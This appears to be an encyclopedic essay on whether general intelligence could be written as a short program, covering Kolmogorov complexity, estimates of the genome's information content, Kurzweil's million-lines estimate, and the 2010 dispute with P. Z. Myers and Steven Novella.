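# Arguments that general intelligence has a short description

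## The claim, and what "short" means

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to achieve goals across a very wide range of tasks and environments. A machine that had it at or above the human level would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers have disagreed since at least 1950 about how complicated such a machine would need to be. Some expect a large collection of different mechanisms with no compact algorithm underlying them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held this view: "The trick is that there is no trick." Others hold that general intelligence rests on one compact algorithm that a person who understood it could write down in full.

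The compact-algorithm thesis is that some program, short by the standards of ordinary software, would develop general intelligence if it ran on an adequate computer and had ordinary experience to learn from.

People who take the thesis seriously disagree on what counts as short. Michael Nielsen sets the limit at a thousand lines of code in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He likes the thesis and thinks researchers should work as though it were true, but he doubts that anyone will find a program that small. The AI researcher François Chollet has suggested fewer than 10,000 lines, working on a large knowledge base, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of a podcast from March 2026. The show notes from Y Combinator, which produced the podcast, list a chapter on the same question.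 The game programmer John Carmack told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2022 that AGI would probably take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions", according to the transcript at transcript.lol. Arguments from the size of the genome, of which the inventor Ray Kurzweil's is the best known, measure length in megabytes.

### Short, findable, cheap, and within a small team's reach

Carmack added that a single individual could conceivably write this code. That claim needs its own support. People who accept that the program is short often assume that it is also easy to find, that it takes little compute to run, or that a small team could produce it, but none of these follows from its length.

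A short program can still be hard to find. A program of 1,000 bits takes up as much room as 125 typed characters, less than two lines of this text. But there are 2^1000 strings of that length, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, so nobody could find the right one by trying them all. Somebody has to understand the problem first, and the program's length is a poor guide to how long that takes.

A short program can also need a vast amount of computation. A few pages of code would be enough to play perfect chess by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer that anyone could build would finish choosing the first move. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, fits in one equation but needs unlimited computation.

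A small team would need a program that it could find and had the resources to run, and it would need to get there before larger groups did. A compact result can also come at the end of a very long collective effort. Nielsen recounts that during an unruly debate between AI enthusiasts and sceptics in the 1980s, the mathematician Jack Schwartz said some of the developments under discussion might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen thinks the key ideas will be simple and powerful, but that there will have to be many of them.

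The thesis mattered to people who expected AGI from a single insight because one person can hold a short program in mind and finish it. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail* reports Carmack's belief that AGI was half a dozen insights away, and he set to work on it independently. In AI safety, the same expectation supported the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team with little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to a superhuman one within weeks or months. Steven Byrnes still defends a version of this scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), basing his case on an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

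### Bits and Kolmogorov complexity

A bit is one binary digit, a 0 or a 1. It is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Eight bits make a byte, enough to store one typed character, and a million bytes make a megabyte. A program is text, so its length can be measured in bits. A program with a thousand lines of forty characters each is 40,000 bytes, or 320,000 bits.

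Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived in the 1960s at a way of using program length to measure the complexity of anything that one can write as a string of symbols. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory. This is the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

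K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Written out, the first million decimal digits of pi take about 3.3 million bits, because each digit is one of ten symbols and so takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits. But a program of a few hundred characters, say 3,000 bits, can generate them in order. The program also has to contain the number one million so that it stops at the right digit, which adds about twenty bits. Generating a billion digits would take only ten bits more. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) states that the complexity of the first n digits of pi grows only as the logarithm of n.

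The coin flips, by contrast, almost certainly have no program much shorter than the instruction "print" followed by all million bits. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n−20 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million has a program more than twenty bits shorter than itself. Most strings have no short description, so if general intelligence has one, that is a substantive fact about intelligence.

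No program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity. One can keep finding shorter programs for a string, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain, but in general one cannot tell whether the latest is close to the shortest. For example, a short program can generate the digits of pi, but someone who did not know about pi would take them for noise. They pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, and an ordinary file compressor such as gzip saves almost nothing on them beyond what comes from using only ten symbols. The evidence for the thesis is therefore lopsided, because a working program of 10,000 lines would prove that general intelligence has a description at least that short, but no number of failed attempts could show that no such description exists.

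### The cost of changing the computer

All these lengths depend on the reference machine, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program for U that reads and runs programs written for V. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a program that runs on U and prints x. Its length is the sum of the two programs' lengths, so c is the length of the interpreter, which Solomonoff called the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other. This constant depends on U and V but not on x. The same argument works in the other direction, using an interpreter that runs U-programs on V.

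For very long strings a fixed constant hardly matters, and most of the mathematics concerns how complexity grows as strings get longer. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic" and warn that a bare statement of the form K(a) = b means little. The thesis about intelligence is close to a statement of that form because it gives a numerical length for one finite object, so the size of the constant c matters.

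In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) collect guesses about the size of c. Kolmogorov thought that reasonable machines would disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Leonid Levin wanted a machine for which the disagreement would be a few tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues are less hopeful and put c between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, by rough analogy with 8-bit home computers, on which an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. Much smaller universal machines do exist. John Tromp designed a minimal language, binary lambda calculus, in which its own interpreter takes 232 bits. The IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, lists his C version of the same machine at 650 bytes, more than twenty times as long. However, users of a tiny language must build from scratch what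 a larger language supplies ready-made.

Set beside the sizes that people propose for AGI, with forty characters to the line, the figures look like this:

| Item | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Tromp's machine in its own language | 232 | 29 |
| Tromp's machine in C | 5,200 | 650 |
| Range for c in Bauwens and colleagues | 10,000–100,000 | 1,250–12,500 |
| A thousand lines of code | 320,000 | 40,000 |
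| A million coin flips | 1,000,000 | 125,000 |
| Ten thousand lines of code | 3,200,000 | 400,000 |
| One megabyte | 8,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Between two plain programming languages, c could amount to almost a third of a thousand-line program but only about one per cent of a megabyte. If there were nothing else to consider, claims stated in megabytes would barely depend on the choice of language.

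The theorem puts no upper limit on c. Müller's *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible* gives an extreme case. A computer could have the results of a million coin tosses built in, so that the one-bit program "0" prints the whole sequence. If a program begins with "1", the computer runs the remaining bits as a normal machine would. This computer is still universal, but on it the million tosses have a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of everything else is one bit higher than on the normal machine. This is obviously a cheat, yet Müller found no mathematical way to rule it out. He tried ranking computers by how hard they are for other computers to imitate, proved that the ranking does not exist for the set of all computers, and argued that any similar attempt must fail too, so which machines are "natural" remains a matter of judgement.

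Less contrived versions of this trick occur in practice. A line of code that calls a large software library looks short only because the library is treated as part of the reference machine and so isn't counted. The genome is a harder case. It is a program for a living cell, and to rewrite it as a program for a computer, we would have to add a description of the chemistry by which a DNA sequence gives rise to a body. An argument that counts only the genome leaves out this description. Nobody has written it, and nobody knows whether it would take up kilobytes or many megabytes.

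### The child machine and its education

A further question is what the short program describes. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage, which by his figure was half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could fill the store in fifty years (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion) if none of their work was discarded, though he thought a faster method was desirable.

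Turing suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a notebook fresh from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily, but he gave no evidence about how much mechanism a child has. He left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to give it a complete system of logical inference, in which case definitions and propositions would fill most of its store. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed. Experimenters would have to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. He likened this process to evolution, though he hoped an intelligent experimenter would be faster than natural selection.

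Turing's division separates the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into skill and knowledge, from the learned content, which a brain stores in its synapses and an artificial neural network in its weights. "Intelligence has a short description" means something different for each. Said of an educated adult, it would mean that every word, face, street plan and trade skill in that person's head compresses into a few megabytes or less, and there is little reason to believe it. Said of the learner, it means that a short program could acquire all this from suitable experience. One can write the relation down using conditional complexity, K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has y as input:

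K(adult mind | experience) ≤ K(learner) + c

Here "experience" has to include any random events that affected the learning. The left-hand side can be small even when the adult mind and the experience are both enormous. Chollet makes the same division, since his 10,000 lines include the code "operating on" a knowledge base but not the knowledge itself.

Much of the disagreement with Minsky is about which abilities are learned and which are built in. If children pick up grammar with a general learning procedure, grammar is part of the education and adds nothing to the length of the program. Somebody would have to write it into the child machine if children are born with it. The same goes for reflexes, drives and the signals that make some outcomes rewarding. A newborn brain's innate design contains the learning algorithm and may contain a good deal else, so the child machine's program could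 be long even if its learning algorithm is short.

### Five kinds of evidence

Supporters of the thesis draw on evidence from genetics, evolution, neuroscience, mathematics and existing machines. For the genetic argument, they would have to show that the human genome, which must carry the inherited instructions for the brain's innate design, holds few enough bits, and that translating those instructions from cell to computer does not add so many that the description is no longer short. For the evolutionary argument, they would have to show that natural selection lacked the time or the strength to write a long design for intelligence into the genome. Neuroscientists would need to find that all areas of the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, learn in essentially the same way, and that what lies outside it adds little to the length of the design. Mathematicians would need to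 define an ideal agent in a way that stays short when the agent has only finite computation. AI researchers would need to show with working systems that a small body of code, libraries included, can produce broad ability from data.

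## How much information the human genome holds

DNA is a text in four letters, A, C, G and T, which stand for four chemical bases. Each base on one strand pairs with a fixed partner on the other, so it is enough to write down one strand. Choosing among four letters takes log₂ 4, or 2, bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which gives:

3.1 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits

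6.2 × 10^9 bits ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes, or 775 megabytes

Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* counts both, for a total of 1.49 gigabytes. But the two copies are almost identical, so the second adds very little information, and most people who argue from the genome count only one.

The simplest form of the argument treats the size of the whole genome as an upper bound on the data needed to build a mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped to found the field of AI safety, made this argument in a mailing list post, *raw genome length not a good measure of organism complexity* (Yudkowsky, 1997). He called the raw genome "a paltry 750M" and pointed out that his hard drive held more. He argued that the bound would hold even if nine tenths of the genome was padding. This is correct if the genome carries all of the brain's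 innate design, which some biologists deny.

The genome's 775 megabytes are a loose upper bound. At forty characters per line, they equal about 19 million lines of code, more than any one person writes. Genome length is also a poor guide to an organism's complexity. The sea urchin genome has 814 million base pairs, a quarter of the usual mammalian figure, yet Sandwalk (2008), a biochemist's blog, reports a preliminary count of 23,300 genes, about the same as for humans. A tighter bound requires showing how much of the genome could be left out.

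### Kurzweil's million lines

Kurzweil set out to find a tighter bound. In 2010 he said that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the human brain. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed with the figure, according to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, which carried an attack on the claim by the biologist P. Z. Myers. Kurzweil's calculation had four steps:

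1. Three billion base pairs make six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
2. Removing redundancy by lossless compression leaves about 50 million bytes, a reduction of 16 to 1.
3. About half of that, 25 million bytes, describes the brain.
4. At 25 bytes a line, 25 million bytes is a million lines.

Kurzweil had been giving different numbers for years. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) put the "active part" of the genome at 23 megabytes, about 3 per cent of the full 775 megabytes. He reached this figure by leaving out the 97 per cent that, by the estimates of the time, made no proteins and appeared to be useless, and he applied no compression to the rest.

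Three years later he gave the same figure of 23 million bytes but described a different method. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (Partisan Review, 2002) puts the brain's design at twelve million bytes. On the next page he explained that lossless compression at about 30 to 1 reduces the genome to 23 million bytes, half of which specifies the brain. In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk published by Edge, "routine data compression" achieves the same ratio, but all 23 million bytes describe the brain's initial conditions. Keeping three per cent of a text shortens it 33-fold, so the 30 to 1 ratio probably comes from the earlier step of discarding most of the genome, which he now called compression.

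Kurzweil (2007) raised his estimate of the compressed genome's size to between 50 and 100 million bytes. He now included so-called junk DNA because, he argued, it affects gene expression. He attributed the reduction from the genome's uncompressed size to lossless compression and "knowledge of the structure of the genome". The lower end of his range became the standard figure. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him describing 50 million bytes as "a level of complexity we can handle".

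A factor of two or four makes little difference to Kurzweil's broader point that the design is far smaller than the finished brain. The more important problem is that lossless compression cannot do what he claims.

### What compressors do to DNA

Lossless compression shortens a text so that the original can be recovered exactly. Ordinary compressors work poorly on DNA. Gzip, for example, replaces strings that have occurred recently with pointers to the earlier copy. DNA has few exact repeats close together, so gzip usually needs slightly more than the 2 bits per base it would take to give each letter a two-bit code.

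Programs written for DNA do better. One of the strongest is GeCo3, which Silva, Pratas and Pinho describe in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (2020). It predicts each base from those before it by combining many statistical models, some of which tolerate errors in repeats or look for repeats that run backwards on the opposite strand. A small neural network learns how much weight to give each model. Better predictions let the program record the actual base in fewer bits. GeCo3 compresses a human chromosome to about 1.6 bits per base, and at that rate the whole genome would take 620 megabytes. Asimov Press puts the best saving without outside data at about 25 per cent, which would be 1.5 bits per base and 580 megabytes.

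The measured compression ratio is about 1.3 to 1. There are good reasons to think that no program will come near 16 to 1, which would mean an average of 0.125 bits per base. No one can compute the genome's Kolmogorov complexity, though, so a better program might in principle find order that existing ones have missed.

Kurzweil's own example of repetition accounts for little of the genome. He cites Alu, a sequence of 300 letters that he says occurs 300,000 times. Those copies add up to 90 million letters, about three per cent of the genome. Later counts found more than a million copies, making up about a tenth of the genome, but deleting all of them would still leave nine tenths of the text.

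A compressor also can't delete the copies, because most of them are tens of millions of years old and each has picked up its own mutations, which a lossless program has to record. Suppose a copy differs from the standard version at one letter in ten. Marking which letters have changed takes about 0.47 bits per letter on average, and recording what they changed to takes another 0.16, for a total of 0.63. That is five times the average that Kurzweil needs, even though the copies are the easiest part of the genome to compress.

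Recognisable repeats of all kinds make up roughly half the genome. Even if storing them took no space, the other half would still take close to 2 bits per letter, because compressors can remove almost no redundancy from it. The compression ratio would then be about 2 to 1.

Much higher compression ratios appear in the literature. Stanford Engineering's *Making personalized medicine practical* reports that a team reduced the genome of James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, to 2.5 megabytes, or about 300 to 1. The program stored only the differences between his genome and a reference human genome, so the result is an upper bound on the conditional complexity K(Watson's genome | reference genome). The 2.5 megabytes indicate how similar two people are, but leave out nearly everything they share, including the design of the brain.

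### Compressing and discarding

If 900 pages of a thousand-page manual are random typing, a compressor can hardly shorten those pages, because it has to preserve them exactly. An editor who knows they are worthless can cut them without losing anything a reader needs.

Kurzweil's argument needs the editor. To bound the length of a design for the brain, there is no need to reproduce any particular person's genome. It is enough to describe some genome that would build an equivalent organism:

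min { K(g) : g is a genome that builds an equivalent organism }

This can be far smaller than the complexity of a person's actual genome. Sometimes a stretch of DNA matters only for its length, for example because it keeps two other stretches apart. An instruction to insert 10,000 arbitrary letters could replace it and would take a few dozen bits.

The minimum may also be lower than a count of useful letters suggests, because the genetic code is redundant. Cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three letters, each of which takes 6 bits to write. The 64 possible groups have only 21 meanings (twenty amino acids and "stop"), so 4.4 bits would be enough. The protein-coding part of the genome, about 34 million letters, takes up 8.5 megabytes as DNA but only about 6.2 megabytes as a list of amino acids.

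Discarding letters is therefore legitimate, and Kurzweil did so in 1999. But justifying it takes biological evidence that those letters could change without harm, which no compression program can provide. The 97 per cent he discarded was too much, because DNA that makes no protein can still control when and where genes are active.

### Estimates of the functional fraction

The functional fraction is the share of the genome whose sequence matters to the organism and is preserved by selection. Biologists have tried to measure it in several ways, with very different results.

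The highest well-known figure comes from ENCODE, an international project to catalogue what the genome's DNA does. *An integrated encyclopedia of DNA elements in the human genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) assigned a biochemical function to 80 per cent of the genome, or about 620 megabytes. The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, in at least one of the cell types it examined, the cell copied it into RNA, a protein bound to it, or its packaging showed one of several chemical signatures.

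Those events can happen without benefiting the organism, which is why many molecular biologists objected to the word "function." In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) also distinguish between taking part in biochemical processes, as much of the genome does, and being strongly shaped by selection. They cite experiments in yeast and bacteria that measured how strongly random DNA sequences drive gene expression. If random DNA can be active, activity is weak evidence that a sequence carries information. ENCODE's figure is useful as a measure of activity, but it should not be used to estimate description length.

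A second method estimates how much functional DNA a population could maintain. A child is born with roughly 70 new mutations. Suppose one in five of the mutations that land in functional DNA is harmful. If 80 per cent of the genome were functional, each child would have 70 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 11.2, new harmful mutations. In the simplest model, each couple would need to have 2 × e^11.2 children, about 146,000, for selection to remove these mutations as fast as they arise. If 10 per cent of the genome were functional, each couple would need about eight.

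Dan Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, used reasoning of this kind to argue that at most 25 per cent of the genome, or 194 megabytes, is functional, and thought 10 to 15 per cent more likely. The same idea appears in the passage that Yudkowsky was answering in 1997, which says that the mammalian genome has room for almost three million proteins, but that copying errors limit any organism to perhaps 60,000 essential ones.

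Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) challenge this ceiling in *Mutational load and the functional fraction of the human genome*. They object that the simple model compares everyone with a person who has no harmful mutations, who is extremely unlikely to exist. They instead compare the average person with the fittest person likely to be born. The necessary differences in fertility are then much smaller, and they conclude that mutations probably do not limit the functional fraction very much. This removes an argument against a high functional fraction but does not provide evidence for one.

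Comparisons between species give the most direct evidence of how much of the genome is functional. Mutations accumulate freely over millions of years in sequences that do nothing, but selection removes most of them from functional sequences. Functional sequences therefore stay more similar across species than expected by chance.

Rands and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked at where letters had been inserted or deleted since two species diverged. In useless DNA these changes fall at random, which predicts how often long stretches without any should occur. An excess of such stretches shows that selection has removed insertions and deletions. They estimated the constrained share at 8.2 per cent, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 per cent, or 55 to 71 megabytes. Only 2.2 per cent had stayed constrained in both humans and mice since the two lineages separated, so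 DNA gains and loses function over time, and comparisons with distant species miss much of the functional DNA.

Sandwalk reached a similar total by adding up the known kinds of functional DNA. Its tally, last updated in 2011, classes 8.7 per cent of the genome as functional, 65 per cent as junk and 26.3 per cent as unknown but probably junk.

In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas and colleagues (2023) used a much larger set of genomes, from 240 species, to measure how slowly each part of the human genome had changed. They used old repeats as the standard for DNA that does nothing. At least 332 million bases (10.7 per cent of the genome, or 83 megabytes) had changed more slowly than these repeats. The evidence was strong enough to identify 101 million of those bases individually. These take up 25 megabytes, and about 80 per cent of them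 lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes.

All these conversions assume 2 bits for every functional base, and that is often too many. Hledík and colleagues define the information at a site by how far selection shifts the odds of finding each letter there. If all four letters would be equally likely without selection, and selection changes their probabilities to p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the information is

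D = Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / ¼)

When only one letter works at a site, D is 2 bits. When selection favours one letter but tolerates the others, so that it appears 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, D is 0.64 bits. The estimate could also be too low, because a single bit can be spread over many sites under selection so weak that a comparison of species may not detect it. Population geneticists have also tried to calculate from theory how much information selection could have stored, but the best supported measurement of what the genome does hold is between 50 and 100 megabytes for the whole body.

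### How much of it concerns the brain

Kurzweil asserts the figure of one half without a supporting count of genes or regulatory DNA, and it is hard to say what such a count should include.

The Human Protein Atlas, a Swedish project that maps where in the body each gene is active, has found that about four fifths of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes are active in the brain. Most of these are also active in other organs and do work that any cell needs, such as building membranes, burning sugar and copying DNA. Just over 2,500 genes, about an eighth of the 20,000, are markedly more active in the brain than elsewhere.

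Four fifths is too high if the aim is to write software, because some of those genes do jobs that a program doesn't need, such as burning sugar. An eighth is probably too low, because a gene that helps to shape both the brain and the limbs is still part of the brain's design, just as a shared library counts toward the length of each program that uses it. Both figures also count only genes, but most conserved DNA lies outside the protein-coding sequence, and nobody has reliably divided that DNA between the brain and the rest of the body. One gene may have several regulatory stretches, each for a different organ.

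Applying the two shares to the conserved DNA gives a rough range of 8 to 66 megabytes. The low end is an eighth of the estimate by Rands and colleagues, and the high end is four fifths of the estimate by Christmas and colleagues. Kurzweil's 25 megabytes falls inside this range, so it is a reasonable guess, though his method could not have produced it.

### From megabytes to lines of code

The last step divides 25 million bytes by 25 bytes a line to get a million lines. At the 40 characters a line used for the earlier comparisons, the result would be 625,000 lines. But Kurzweil gives the 25 million bytes as the size after compression, and programmers count lines of uncompressed source code, which is repetitive. A standard compressor shrinks source code to a quarter of its size or less, so 25 megabytes of compressed information corresponds to at least 100 megabytes of source code, or 2.5 million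 lines of 40 characters. None of these figures includes the cell's chemistry, which a program for an ordinary computer might also have to describe.

The table assumes 25 bytes per line of code, as Kurzweil does, so that its figures can be compared with his estimate of a million lines. It leaves out ENCODE's figure of 80 per cent of the genome because that figure measures biochemical activity.

| Estimate | Covers | Megabytes | Lines of code |
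|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of the constrained DNA in Rands and colleagues | Brain | 8 | 320,000 |
| Individually identified bases in Christmas and colleagues | Whole body | 25 | 1.0 million |
| Constrained DNA in Rands and colleagues | Whole body | 64 | 2.5 million |
| Four fifths of the constrained DNA in Christmas and colleagues | Brain | 66 | 2.7 million |
| Functional DNA in Sandwalk | Whole body | 67 | 2.7 million |
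| Constrained DNA in Christmas and colleagues | Whole body | 83 | 3.3 million |
| Graur's ceiling | Whole body | 194 | 7.8 million |
| Lossless compression at GeCo3's rate | Whole genome | 620 | 25 million |
| Two bits for every base | Whole genome | 775 | 31 million |

The highest figure is almost a hundred times the lowest, but even the highest is under a gigabyte. The lowest is equivalent to 320,000 lines of code, which is 32 times Chollet's 10,000. The genome could therefore hold a program of 10,000 lines, but this is not evidence that such a program exists.

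## The 2010 dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

Kurzweil presented his estimate of a million lines of code in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference named after the point at which machines would surpass human intelligence. He said critics thought the brain was too complicated to emulate, and replied that researchers were now applying exponentially improving technology to the problem.

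The dispute began with Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, written for Wired. It reported that a computer simulation of the brain might be "only a decade away" and that a million lines of code might be enough. It then explained the million lines with the genome arithmetic, beginning with "The design of the brain is in the genome." This order makes the arithmetic read like the first step of a plan for building the simulation. But the article also quotes Kurzweil saying that the real objective is to understand how the brain works, not necessarily to simulate it, and that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. A later version, Ganapati (2010), *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2030*, changes one decade to two.

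Sejnowski's agreement gave the estimate some scientific credibility. In *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (Sejnowski, 2010), published that April, he had noted that some people expected the first results of reverse-engineering the brain within the decade.

### Myers's objections

Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked the claim on 17 August in the blog post that Gizmodo reprinted. He called the premise that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false".

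Myers's main objection was that the genome is data and not the program. He argued that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and some conditional rules about when cells use them, while the program is the organism's development from a single cell, during which those rules and the environment interact. Deriving a brain simulator from the genome would therefore require simulating all of development, and Myers thought Kurzweil had no idea how large that problem was.

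The genome counts toward the length of the description even if it is data, because a description has to include both the program and the data. The objection is stronger when applied to the translation from cell to computer, which Kurzweil left out of his 25 million bytes.

Myers also argued that the sequence is not enough to determine the brain. Which genes a cell uses depends on its surroundings and on the history of "a few hundred billion cells", each affecting the others. He wrote that biologists understood only a tiny fraction of these interactions, and that the brain is much more than the sum of the DNA letters that encode its proteins.

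Myers supported his argument with two proteins picked at random from a database. He said Kurzweil's method would reduce RHEB, which has 184 amino acids, to about 12 bytes, and FABP7, which has 132, to 8. He seems to have allowed one byte per amino acid and divided by Kurzweil's compression ratio of 16 to 1. That ratio is an average over a genome that is mostly dispensable, so it should not apply to a working gene. At 4.4 bits per amino acid, RHEB takes about 100 bytes and FABP7 about 72.

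Myers argued that nobody could work out from the sequence what RHEB does, and the exact number of bytes matters little to this point. Biologists learned by experiment that RHEB activates a group of proteins called MTORC1, which adjusts a cell's protein production to its supply of nutrients, and inhibits a second group, MTORC2. Myers concluded that one cannot understand RHEB without understanding the proteins it works with.

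FABP7 illustrates how hard it is to predict when and where a cell will make a protein. In a 2005 mouse study that Myers quotes, Anthony and colleagues found that radial glia, cells in the developing brain that give rise to neurons, can use the FABP7 gene only if a short stretch of DNA next to it is present. Mice without Notch1 and Notch3, two receptors that pick up signals from neighbouring cells, also made much less of the protein in their forebrains.

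Both examples are good evidence that nobody can tell how a brain works from its genes, but weaker evidence that the brain's design takes a long description. The genome also contains the genes for RHEB's partners and the Notch receptors, and the switch next to FABP7, so a count of the whole genome already includes them.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied on 20 August that his prediction was for two decades, not one, and concerned understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. He said Myers had mistaken the purpose of the genome figure, which was "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering". He had offered it, along with other arguments, against the idea that a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. He conceded that the route from genome to brain is complex, but argued that the genome still limits how much information the brain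 can hold before it interacts with its environment.

If the genome carries the brain's innate design, that design is far shorter than trillions of lines of code, and Kurzweil did not need his doubtful compression ratio to show this. At 25 bytes a line, a trillion lines would take up 25 terabytes, about 32,000 times the size of the whole uncompressed genome.

Kurzweil had also acknowledged the role of development years earlier. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that a list of the brain's connections would hold a million times more information than the genome. He explained the gap by saying that the genome specifies processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves. This is similar to Myers's description of a brain that develops through interactions between cells.

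Kurzweil also argued in his reply that the brain's structure is highly repetitive. The cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, contains a module of four types of neuron that he said is repeated about ten billion times. The cortex has a more complicated module for recognising patterns, which he said is repeated about a billion times. He acknowledged that the connections between modules also carry information, but thought they were highly repetitive too. If he was right, a short program could describe each module once and then give rules for copying and connecting it.

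### Myers's second post

Myers responded the next day in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He wrote that the date did not matter to him because Kurzweil had given no reason for choosing any date. He then challenged the upper bound, arguing that if a seed of information starts a process and later interactions keep adding information, the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result.

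He used an Intel processor as an example. The number of transistors in it is no reason to think that operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word contain little information. A programmer who wrote a perfect emulator of the processor would still not have the game *Halo: Reach*. People can buy the game and install it, but the software of a human mind is not for sale, so somebody would have to reverse-engineer that as well.

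A transistor count is a poor counterpart to the genome because it gives the number of parts in a finished machine, as a neuron count does for a brain, rather than the length of the design. The analogy would still refute the claim that 25 megabytes account for everything an adult knows, but Kurzweil had not claimed this. He had said that the simulation would need training. Microsoft's programmers had to write Word before anyone could install it, whereas a child acquires much of its "software" by learning from the world. Myers's analogy therefore counts against Kurzweil only if a brain needs a great deal of design that it can neither get from the genome nor learn.

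Myers accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays. Pyramidal neurons, one of its main cell types, are instantly recognisable, yet each is "as unique as a snowflake". He said these differences matter and that the genome does not specify them. A simulation with identical pyramidal neurons would not produce even a generic human brain, let alone Kurzweil's.

If the genome does not specify these differences, most of them must come from chance or experience. A program can generate chance differences with a few lines of code and acquire others by learning. The program would need to be long only if a generic brain depended on particular differences that neither chance nor experience would supply, and Myers gave no example of such a difference.

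The rest of Myers's post was about how soon anyone would understand the brain. He complained that Kurzweil had not measured how much neuroscientists already knew or how much they still had to learn, and had not explained how the reverse-engineering would work. He wrote that exponential growth was no answer, because a penny in the bank also grows exponentially and will not be a million dollars in 20 years. He expected "a long hard slog" in physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development.

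By this point both men agreed that decoding the genome would not be enough to reverse-engineer the brain, and Myers acknowledged that Kurzweil was now saying so clearly. They still disagreed about whether the genome's size sets an upper bound on the length of the brain's design. Myers did not say how much of the information added during development a working brain needs, or where a newborn reliably gets it if not from the genome. Kurzweil did not explain why a short design should be quick to understand. Kurzweil's estimate of the design's length and all of Myers's complaints about the timetable could be correct at the same time.

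### Novella's assessment

On 23 August, the neurologist and blogger Steven Novella sided with Kurzweil on several points in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (Novella, 2010). He wrote that researchers were already reverse-engineering the brain with computer models, and he expected them to succeed eventually. He also accepted that some technologies improve exponentially, as DNA sequencing had during the Human Genome Project.

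Novella thought that Kurzweil had picked favourable examples. The last tenth of the genome was no harder to decode than the first, whereas some problems get much harder as researchers approach a full solution. His example was speech recognition, Kurzweil's own speciality, where each gain in accuracy seemed to take more work than the one before. He expected brain research to get harder in the same way.

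Novella agreed more with Myers than with Kurzweil about the genome. Kurzweil had written about the brain before it interacts with its environment, and Novella replied that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and binocular vision develops only in someone who sees with both eyes. The motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. He concluded that this process adds information to the brain, and that the genome constrains the result less than Kurzweil supposed.

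Novella's examples show that a brain needs input to develop, which doesn't mean that its design is long. Nearly every child is exposed to light, gravity and speech, and a machine could be too, without anyone adding them to its program. Turing's child machine would also have been useless without an education. Novella's objection is stronger against attempts to measure the bound directly. Activity in the womb has already shaped a newborn's brain, so nobody can isolate the innate design by examining it.

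Novella also doubted the argument from repeated modules. He argued that "repeat a billion times" is not an adequate description if each copy has its own meaningful connections to the body and to other parts of the brain. The primary visual cortex is unusually simple in this respect because its neurons form a grid that corresponds to the field of view. Novella knew of no comparable map in the regions that handle abstract thought and planning, and said that nobody yet knew how complex those regions were.

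### The complexity brake

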